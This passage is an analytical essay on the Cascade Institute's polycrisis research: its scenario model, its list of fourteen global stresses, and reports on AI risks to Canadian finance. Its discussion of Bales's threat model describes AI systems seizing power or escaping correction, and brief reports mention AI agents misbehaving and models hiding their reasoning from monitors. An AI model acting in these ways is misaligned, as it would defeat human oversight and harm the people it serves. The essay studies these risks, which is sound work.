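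A scenario's total impact score is the sum of the impact scores between its states. The team reads it as the depth of a basin, or how well a future would withstand disturbance. Hope scores 81, well above the nine declines, which score 53 to 63. This gives the team some reason to call its basin deep, though Mad Max's is deeper, with a score of 116.

Hope scores higher on another measure in the same output, the consistency value, which is the margin by which a scenario's least secure state outscores the closest alternative. The value is 2 for Hope, 1 for Mad Max and 0 for all nine declines, so a one-point revision could eliminate any of the nine, depending on which score it changed. Some of the nine are also near-duplicates. The second and third scenarios in the table differ only in climate, so their other ten states support warming of 2.5 to 4 degrees and warming above 4 degrees equally. The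 exact number of declines therefore means little, but illiberal decline as a general pattern would probably survive small revisions, since losing one near-duplicate leaves the other.

### Why Hope keeps changing size

*Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), an account of Homer-Dixon's November 2025 webinar, gives Hope about 100,000 scenarios, nine times the August figure, and doesn't establish why. The team may have used a different adjustment rule. Homer-Dixon said in the webinar that the rules are "very important and make a difference to outcomes", and the team was still refining its approach. The figure could also be a slip for "about ten thousand", the rounded number in the August synopsis, since the account's figure for Mad Max, about 500,000, is close to the August one. The account also calls Mad Max the largest basin, although three of the declines were larger.

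Version 3.0, from April 2026, gives Hope 51,733 scenarios and Mad Max 688,451. It uses an "allowed-local" rule, under which only the worst-fitting descriptor changes, and only by a move the team considers possible. Hope's total impact score rose from 81 to 85, even though its 11 states are the same as before and the score does not depend on the adjustment rule, so the team must have revised its scores too. The new rule may therefore not account for all of Hope's growth.

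By August 2026 the figure for Hope was roughly 67,000, compared with 677,000 for Collapse (apparently the new name for Mad Max) and about 1.8 million for Deterioration. The model now had ten attractors instead of 11. Hope had grown sixfold in a year, though the world had not obviously become more hopeful, so its size is best treated as a product of the team's choices. Its existence is better supported, since it appears in all three sets of results.

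The size of the basin matters because the institute has begun to draw policy from it. Homer-Dixon presents each of the 67,000 starting points as a possible target for 2040 that, once reached, should let the world's own causal processes carry it to Hope. In version 3.0 the team found a starting point only two social and two material steps from the present. A step is a permitted move between two states, such as going from low growth to guided growth or cutting the global burden of disease from high to medium, so even four steps could take an enormous amount of work. Since the rule determines which starting points lead to Hope, a different rule could produce different policy targets.

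### Information technology and AI

The model's closest element to AI is information technology, which has three possible states: limited, managed and unmanaged rollout. In version 2.5, the three scenarios with the greatest weight all include unmanaged rollout. Managed rollout is part of Hope, the model's only good future, but does not guarantee one. It is also part of two scenarios with international war, whose combined weight is 15 times Hope's. This combination is plausible because an autocracy at war may well tightly control its technology.

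The team rates each state's wellbeing from 0 to 4, and managed rollout gets 4 regardless of who manages it. Unmanaged rollout gets 0, the same as the failure of industrial food production.

It is hard to tell how much of AI the descriptor covers without the team's detailed definitions. In *Wicked problems, virtuous solutions*, a report on Homer-Dixon's August talk, Hancock (2026) lists "a managed roll out of AI" among the features of Hope, so the descriptor seems at least to include AI. But its states describe only how widely and how carefully people introduce the technology, not how capable AI is or whether it stays under human control. AI systems escaping control would presumably have to count as unmanaged rollout, which would give them the same score as much milder failures of regulation.

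The scoring makes the problem worse, because a score in version 2.5 measures the team's confidence in an effect, not its size, and a zero can mean that the team was too uncertain to judge. The effects of AI on war or the economy by 2040 could be very large but are hard to predict, so they may enter the sums as small numbers or zeros. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes an earlier design with ten systems, in which scores measured the extent of an effect. That is closer to Weimer-Jehle's use of high scores for strong impacts, and it would suit AI better.

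### Whose judgments?

The people who chose the descriptors and their states also did the scoring, and most of them work for the institute. They say they relied on data, scientific studies and other expert knowledge. Even so, *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld, 2026) describes the consistent scenarios this method produces as the fixed points of one panel's judgment, not equilibria estimated from data.

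They criticize the method in general. The scores only rank effects, but adding them assumes that the gap between 1 and 2 equals the gap between 2 and 3. Doubling every score would change nothing, but stretching only the top of the scale could change which scenarios are consistent. Ross and colleagues object more strongly to succession, because it treats expert opinions as measured causal parameters. This objection weakens the institute's basins and pathways more than its list of consistent scenarios, which does not require succession.

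Homer-Dixon and colleagues believe the model can tolerate mistakes because its errors "are generally unbiased and will therefore tend to cancel each other out". That holds for random errors, but errors in the same direction would add up, and the assumption that good things go together is an obvious possible source of them. On the team's ratings, Hope has the best possible state for nine of its 11 descriptors and Mad Max has the worst possible state for eight. These two scenarios also have the highest total impact scores. This pattern would be expected if peace, prosperity and democracy really do reinforce one another, but also if people who value all three were slightly too ready to see them as causes of each other. The results alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

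The finding that democracy is essential has the same weakness. Homer-Dixon said in the webinar that without democracy "there appears no way there" to Hope, but this follows from how the team scored each type of polity. If the invented example instead assumed that autocracies manage technology well and that managed technology strengthens them through surveillance, the signs in the rows for autocracy and managed technology would be reversed, and autocracy with managed technology would become the only consistent pair. The institute may well be right about democracy, but the evidence would have to come from the research behind the scores. The August 2026 results also include a High-tech Autocracy, which Hancock describes as one of only two futures better than today's world, so in the current version democracy may be necessary for Hope but not for every improvement.

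Homer-Dixon reports that, as a check, the team taught Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the structure and mathematics of the Core Model and asked it to fill in its own matrix. After eight hours, Claude returned its scores, 40 percent of which were identical to the team's and 86 percent within one point. Claude's matrix had six attractors, five of them bad and one nearly identical to Hope.

This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that Hope does not depend on the team's exact numbers. But Claude learned from much the same literature as the team and could easily share its assumption that good things go together. The 86 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how many scores are small, since someone who put zero in every cell would be within one point of every score from −1 to 1. Scores from human experts who disagree with the team about democracy or economic growth would be a harder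 test.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their values affect their judgment and that a small team cannot reflect every worldview. They intend to address this mainly through openness, by letting anyone load the matrix into ScenarioWizard, the software they use, and see how changing the scores affects the results. They also promised a codebook, a written justification for every score and tests for bias. By the November webinar they were running sensitivity tests, had 200 pages of rationale to release and were preparing a paper for *Nature*.

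That is a good answer if they follow through. The 2025 synopsis includes the matrix in an appendix but not the justifications for its scores, so outsiders can check the arithmetic of version 2.5 but not yet the reasoning behind it. The slides for version 3.0 list the release of the matrix and its rationales as a future step. In August 2026 the Cascade Institute's project page, *Polycrisis Core Model*, described the aim of an "open, modifiable base model" but listed no matrix file, codebook or journal article about the model.

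## AI as one stress among fourteen

In the Core Model, AI is at most part of one descriptor, information technology. The institute's researchers discuss it at more length in two reports for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies risk for the financial industry. The first surveys all the slow pressures they consider most important, with less than three pages on AI. The second is entirely about AI, but from the viewpoint of Canadian banks, insurers and pension funds. Neither report lists Homer-Dixon as an author.

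### How the list came about

Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in *Global Systemic Stresses*, set out to improve on the annual risk reports that investors read, many of which mix sudden events with long processes. They included only stresses, which analysts can track for years, and left out trigger events. To qualify, a process had to last years or decades, either span several continents or affect most of humanity, and demonstrably weaken a global system's ability to recover from shocks.

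They searched recent risk reports by insurers, governments, think tanks and international bodies, and picked the 14 stresses whose present and foreseeable effects seemed most threatening. They then matched these stresses to nine systems: climate, ecology, economy, infrastructure, health, food, energy, world order, and social order and governance.

| Systems affected | Stresses |
|---|---|
| 6 | Climate heating; changing energy supply; ideological fragmentation and polarization; propagation of artificial intelligence |
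| 5 | Industrial food production; economic headwinds |
| 4 | Ecological degradation; toxicity; zoonotic disease transfer; economic inequality; political-institutional decay; geopolitical transition |
| 3 | Demographic divergence; financial interconnectedness |

One source for the list of fourteen stresses was the World Economic Forum's annual survey, which the institute has criticised for reflecting whatever is in the news. The definition of a stress excludes single events, which removes some of that problem, but a list drawn from other lists will still tend to have the same gaps.

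In 2024, Homer-Dixon showed the Canada School of Public Service an earlier list of 12 stresses, with "Propagation of large language model AI" as number 11. He said it was "somewhat arbitrary which ones you include". His colleagues later added toxicity, separated slow growth from inequality, and dropped the words "large language model".

### What AI does to six systems

Lawrence and colleagues worry mainly that companies and governments are developing and using AI far faster than anyone is learning to govern it. In their account, the stress starts in infrastructure. As operators automate healthcare, energy and supply chains, they come to depend on opaque, lightly regulated and increasingly autonomous systems, and attackers gain new ways to break in.

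In the economy, AI displaces workers and widens inequality. Earlier machines pushed people into more sophisticated work, but AI may eventually outdo people at that too. Lawrence and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts together gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. They contrast this with an International Labour Organization estimate that only one in four people work in an occupation now exposed to displacement.

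AI also disturbs the world order. An arms race to develop it discourages caution and makes miscalculation more likely, especially if one power achieves a breakthrough. States compete for chips and critical minerals. AI also gives criminals and terrorists the power to do harm on a global scale. Within countries, people use it to produce deepfakes and conspiracy theories that reduce trust in institutions, and governments can use it for mass surveillance.

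The last two channels are physical. Data centres' demand for energy is likely to grow 160 percent by 2030, which puts pressure on prices. Data centres also need water for cooling, which could leave less for farms. This is the only reason food is among the six systems.

Lawrence and colleagues add, in a single sentence, that AI creates "non-negligible existential risks to humanity", either through an abrupt catastrophe or through cumulative processes. Their framework suits the cumulative kind much better, because a stress is by definition slow. An AI system that suddenly escaped control would be closer to a trigger event. As indicators for AI, they suggest trackers of incidents and cyberattacks, and an index of how seven leading companies handle safety. None of these measures how capable AI is, although a jump in capability could change the danger more than anything they do measure.

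They caution that the number of systems shows a stress's breadth, not its severity, but it is an imprecise measure even of breadth. Their profile of AI mentions that data centres may more than double their carbon emissions and that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons, yet neither climate nor health is among AI's six systems. Adding both would put AI alone at the top with eight. But they undercount other stresses too. For example, they write elsewhere that climate heating worsens geopolitical instability, but world order is not among climate heating's six systems. The four-way tie at the top therefore depends heavily on which systems they assigned each effect to.

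### Risks to Canadian finance

Collins (2026), in *AI Infrastructure and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions*, divides the risks into operational, investment and downstream ones.

The operational risks come from relying on AI for everyday work such as credit scoring, fraud detection and trading. Most of Canadian institutions' AI runs in the cloud, and three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control about two-thirds of the world's cloud market. A long outage at one of them could therefore disrupt several Canadian banks at once. Data centres also need uninterrupted power, and backup generators last only hours. If developers complete every project planned in Canada, data centres will need 14 percent of the country's electricity by 2030.

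Collins also warns about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In one study, 80 percent of companies reported that their agents had done something unintended. His main example for cyberattacks is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found thousands of security flaws across every major operating system. Concern about the model led the US Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair to call bank chiefs to an urgent meeting in April 2026.

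The investment risks come mostly from concentration. Seven American technology companies make up over 30 percent of the S&P 500 share index, so even a cautious index fund is heavily exposed to AI. Four of them planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Collins cites an estimate that a crash could destroy over US$30 trillion. He does not claim that this is a bubble, but he argues that a bank should prepare for a crash whether or not it thinks AI will be transformative, because railways and the internet both changed the world and still ruined many early investors. This is the most persuasive part of the paper because it depends little on predicting what AI will do.

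Downstream risks reach banks through politics and society. One is a war over Taiwan, whose largest chipmaker produced 70 percent of the world's semiconductors in 2025, according to Collins. Others include job losses that lead to unpaid mortgages, fake videos that move markets, and public opposition that blocked or stalled at least $156 billion of American data centre projects in 2025. Collins thinks financial institutions are least prepared for downstream risks, partly because these risks trigger one another.

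### The drought scenario

He illustrates that with a scenario in six steps:

1. A severe drought hits a region with many data centres. It cuts the water available for cooling, and the heat raises demand for air conditioning, which strains the electricity grid.
2. The data centres have to reduce their operations, and people begin to doubt that cloud services are reliable.
3. The drought continues, and financial services that depend on AI get worse.
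4. The public notices how much water and power AI uses. Political opposition grows, and governments bring in emergency limits on water use and stricter environmental reviews for new projects.
5. Investors lower their forecasts for the growth of data centres, and share prices in the sector fall.
6. The fall spreads through share indexes and related holdings to every institution with a lot of money in AI.

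In the stress-trigger-crisis model, the drought is the trigger, and the stresses are strained grids, dependence on the cloud and a concentrated stock market. The scenario is useful because a bank's technology staff, investment managers and lobbyists would each normally see only one or two of its steps.

Collins calls the scenario plausible but gives no odds. If each of the five later steps had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the first step would lead to the last only about a third of the time. The third step looks the weakest, since big cloud companies have data centres in many regions and can move some work elsewhere. The scenario also leaves out responses that would dampen the crisis, as the institute's causal diagrams often do. For example, a long drought would give operators a strong reason to install the water-reusing cooling systems that Collins describes elsewhere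 in the paper, although some water-saving methods use more electricity.

### How the paper has held up

Collins's forecast that opposition to data centres would intensify did well. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution, all of which Collins had listed. Their opposition did not depend on a drought, so the fourth step of his scenario can happen without the first three. But the measures concern new construction, so they threaten investors long before they affect any bank's computers.

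AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks has grown as fast as Collins feared, but the damage is harder to judge. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, and the models had their safeguards off. The security firm VulnCheck, cited in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), found that attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded software flaws. But because the number of recorded flaws has doubled, the number attackers exploit has also roughly doubled.

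The evidence on jobs remains mixed. Collins cited a Stanford finding that relative employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement* that the gap was 19 percent by August 2026. But Statistics Canada, whose result matters more for a paper addressed to Canadian lenders, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

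### "Low-probability scenarios"

Collins gives about a page and a half to artificial general intelligence (AGI), artificial superintelligence and AI safety. He defines AGI as AI that matches humans in intelligence and self-awareness, and superintelligence as AI that exceeds human capabilities. He reports warnings that superintelligence could escape human control or even cause extinction, and notes that experts disagree sharply about when AGI or superintelligence might arrive. He calls these "low-probability scenarios" that still deserve consideration because the harm could be severe.

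He gives no number and no date, and without a date the phrase means little, because AGI could be unlikely this year and very likely by 2040. The phrase is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 report, which Collins co-wrote. The experts in its survey gave a 50% chance that machines would beat human workers at every task by 2047, which is a more demanding standard than most definitions of AGI.

Forecasts for AGI have since become much shorter. In October 2026 the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Digg reported in November that his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent. Both men may be too confident, since they helped build a company that is trying to create AGI. Hassabis uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities,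 and he does not include self-awareness. Collins's definition requires it, but nobody knows how to test for self-awareness, and it makes little difference to the danger because a system could take someone's job or break into a bank without it.

Results from late 2026 support the same conclusion. Collins quoted a finding from October 2025 that AI's success rates on realistic workplace tasks "remain low". A year later, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October the company also posted manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI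 withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). AI still has clear limits. When Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, the better one achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, according to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026).

All this makes "low-probability" very hard to defend for any period longer than a few years, though it doesn't prove that AGI is close. The 2025 report's wording, "non-negligible", has held up better. Its concern about opacity has too, since the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

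### Catastrophe without a sudden takeover

The best argument for the institute's emphasis on everyday harms comes from an outsider, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), he asks whether such harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He deliberately starts from undramatic assumptions: no single actor dominates the world, change stays slow enough for people to follow, and nobody builds an AI agent with limitless ambitions. He claims only that the danger is plausible enough to investigate.

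His argument has three parts. The first is that AI will cause several harms: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. His list is close to the institute's.

The second is that these harms will make one another worse, mainly because some weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Bales describes four ways this could happen. Inequality could breed unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies could use up institutions' capacity, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people could protect themselves from the harm and lose interest in fixing it. And disinformation could stop people agreeing on what the problem is. Homer-Dixon argues similarly that climate change weakens the governments that would have to stop it.

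The third part is the step to catastrophe, for which Bales sees three main routes. A few people, companies or states could use AI to gain power that nobody can take back. Competition could push everyone to hand more decisions to AI, until systems pursuing narrow goals such as profit or GDP run the world and nobody can correct them. Or, in the familiar scenario, AI systems could seize power themselves. Sceptics say an AI would need to be extraordinarily capable and power-hungry to succeed, but Bales argues that it would need less capability and less desire for power in a polycrisis, because people would already have given AI a great deal of power and would be too divided to notice the threat or resist it.

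Work on misinformation, inequality and weak institutions addresses harms that people already suffer. If Bales is right, it also reduces the risk of extinction, and it is worth doing whatever one believes about superintelligence. That is a strong case for studying AI together with other stresses, as the institute does.

The argument against this view is that Bales's conclusion depends on excluding the fastest and most dangerous possibilities at the start, which the institute can't justify in a general survey of risk. His assumption about pace also looks less safe than it did when he finished the paper in February 2025. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI now helps with the research. People can still follow change at that speed, but it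 may get faster.

The remedies differ too. Better institutions would help a society respond to an AI system that deceives its developers, but they wouldn't tell the developers how to detect the deception or train it away. Bales traces the harms through to catastrophe, while the institute's two reports only name it. The institute is right to look at how AI's effects combine with other stresses, but it gives too little weight to the chance that AI becomes a different kind of problem from the other 13.

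### Agents, governance and a planned economy

Collins has also written most of the institute's shorter pieces on AI. In *What we can learn about AI from Moltbook*, Collins and Boulos discuss Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in early 2026. Over 1.5 million agents joined within days, according to Marek Kowalkiewicz, a professor of digital economy in Queensland. He sent his own bot and found the conversation "mind-numbingly dull". Collins and Boulos thought the excitement hid "real, albeit more prosaic, risks", above all chaos and a lack of accountability. Later events support their view. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal, and Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving.

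Ahead of talks between the United States and China on AI safety, Collins wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, about the two countries' competing visions of AI governance. He and Matt Gerken argued that governments will raise taxes on big technology companies to support workers who lose their jobs to AI.

In *Max – a thought experiment*, which the Cascade Institute lists among its polycrisis research, Edward (Ted) Parson imagines an economy directed by a powerful AI agent called Max. He uses it to reopen an old argument about whether central planning could work better than markets, and whether that would be desirable.

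### What Homer-Dixon says about AI

Homer-Dixon himself has said fairly little about AI, and his name isn't on any of the AI pieces on the institute's polycrisis page. When he was a guest on the podcast Artificial Intelligence and You, his topic was complexity as an existential risk, with AI as one of its causes. His most substantial remarks on AI are his answers to audience questions at his 2024 talk to the Canada School of Public Service.

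One questioner suggested that only AI could analyse a polycrisis. Homer-Dixon saw "enormous potential" in using AI this way and said he would have been sceptical before he attended the Geoffrey Hinton Lecture the previous evening. "We're starting to see what experts call superhuman intelligence," he said, meaning intelligence beyond what any one person can produce. He still doubted that AI could pick up the intuition of someone who had studied the Middle East for decades. His team has since used AI to check the Core Model's scores.

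He also said that AI needs regulation by competent governments, and regretted that so many people were rejecting government altogether. He did not discuss AI escaping human control. In the 2026 interview with the Canada School of Public Service, he doubted that AI will help close the ingenuity gap, but this is a doubt about its usefulness rather than a concern about its dangers.

When the moderator of the 2024 talk asked which stress governments should put first, he chose climate heating: "If we don't solve that, nothing else matters." He judged this by which part of the polycrisis was changing fastest and therefore doing most to change the whole. Climate heating was a reasonable answer in 2024, but by the same test AI has at least as strong a claim to come first at the end of 2026.
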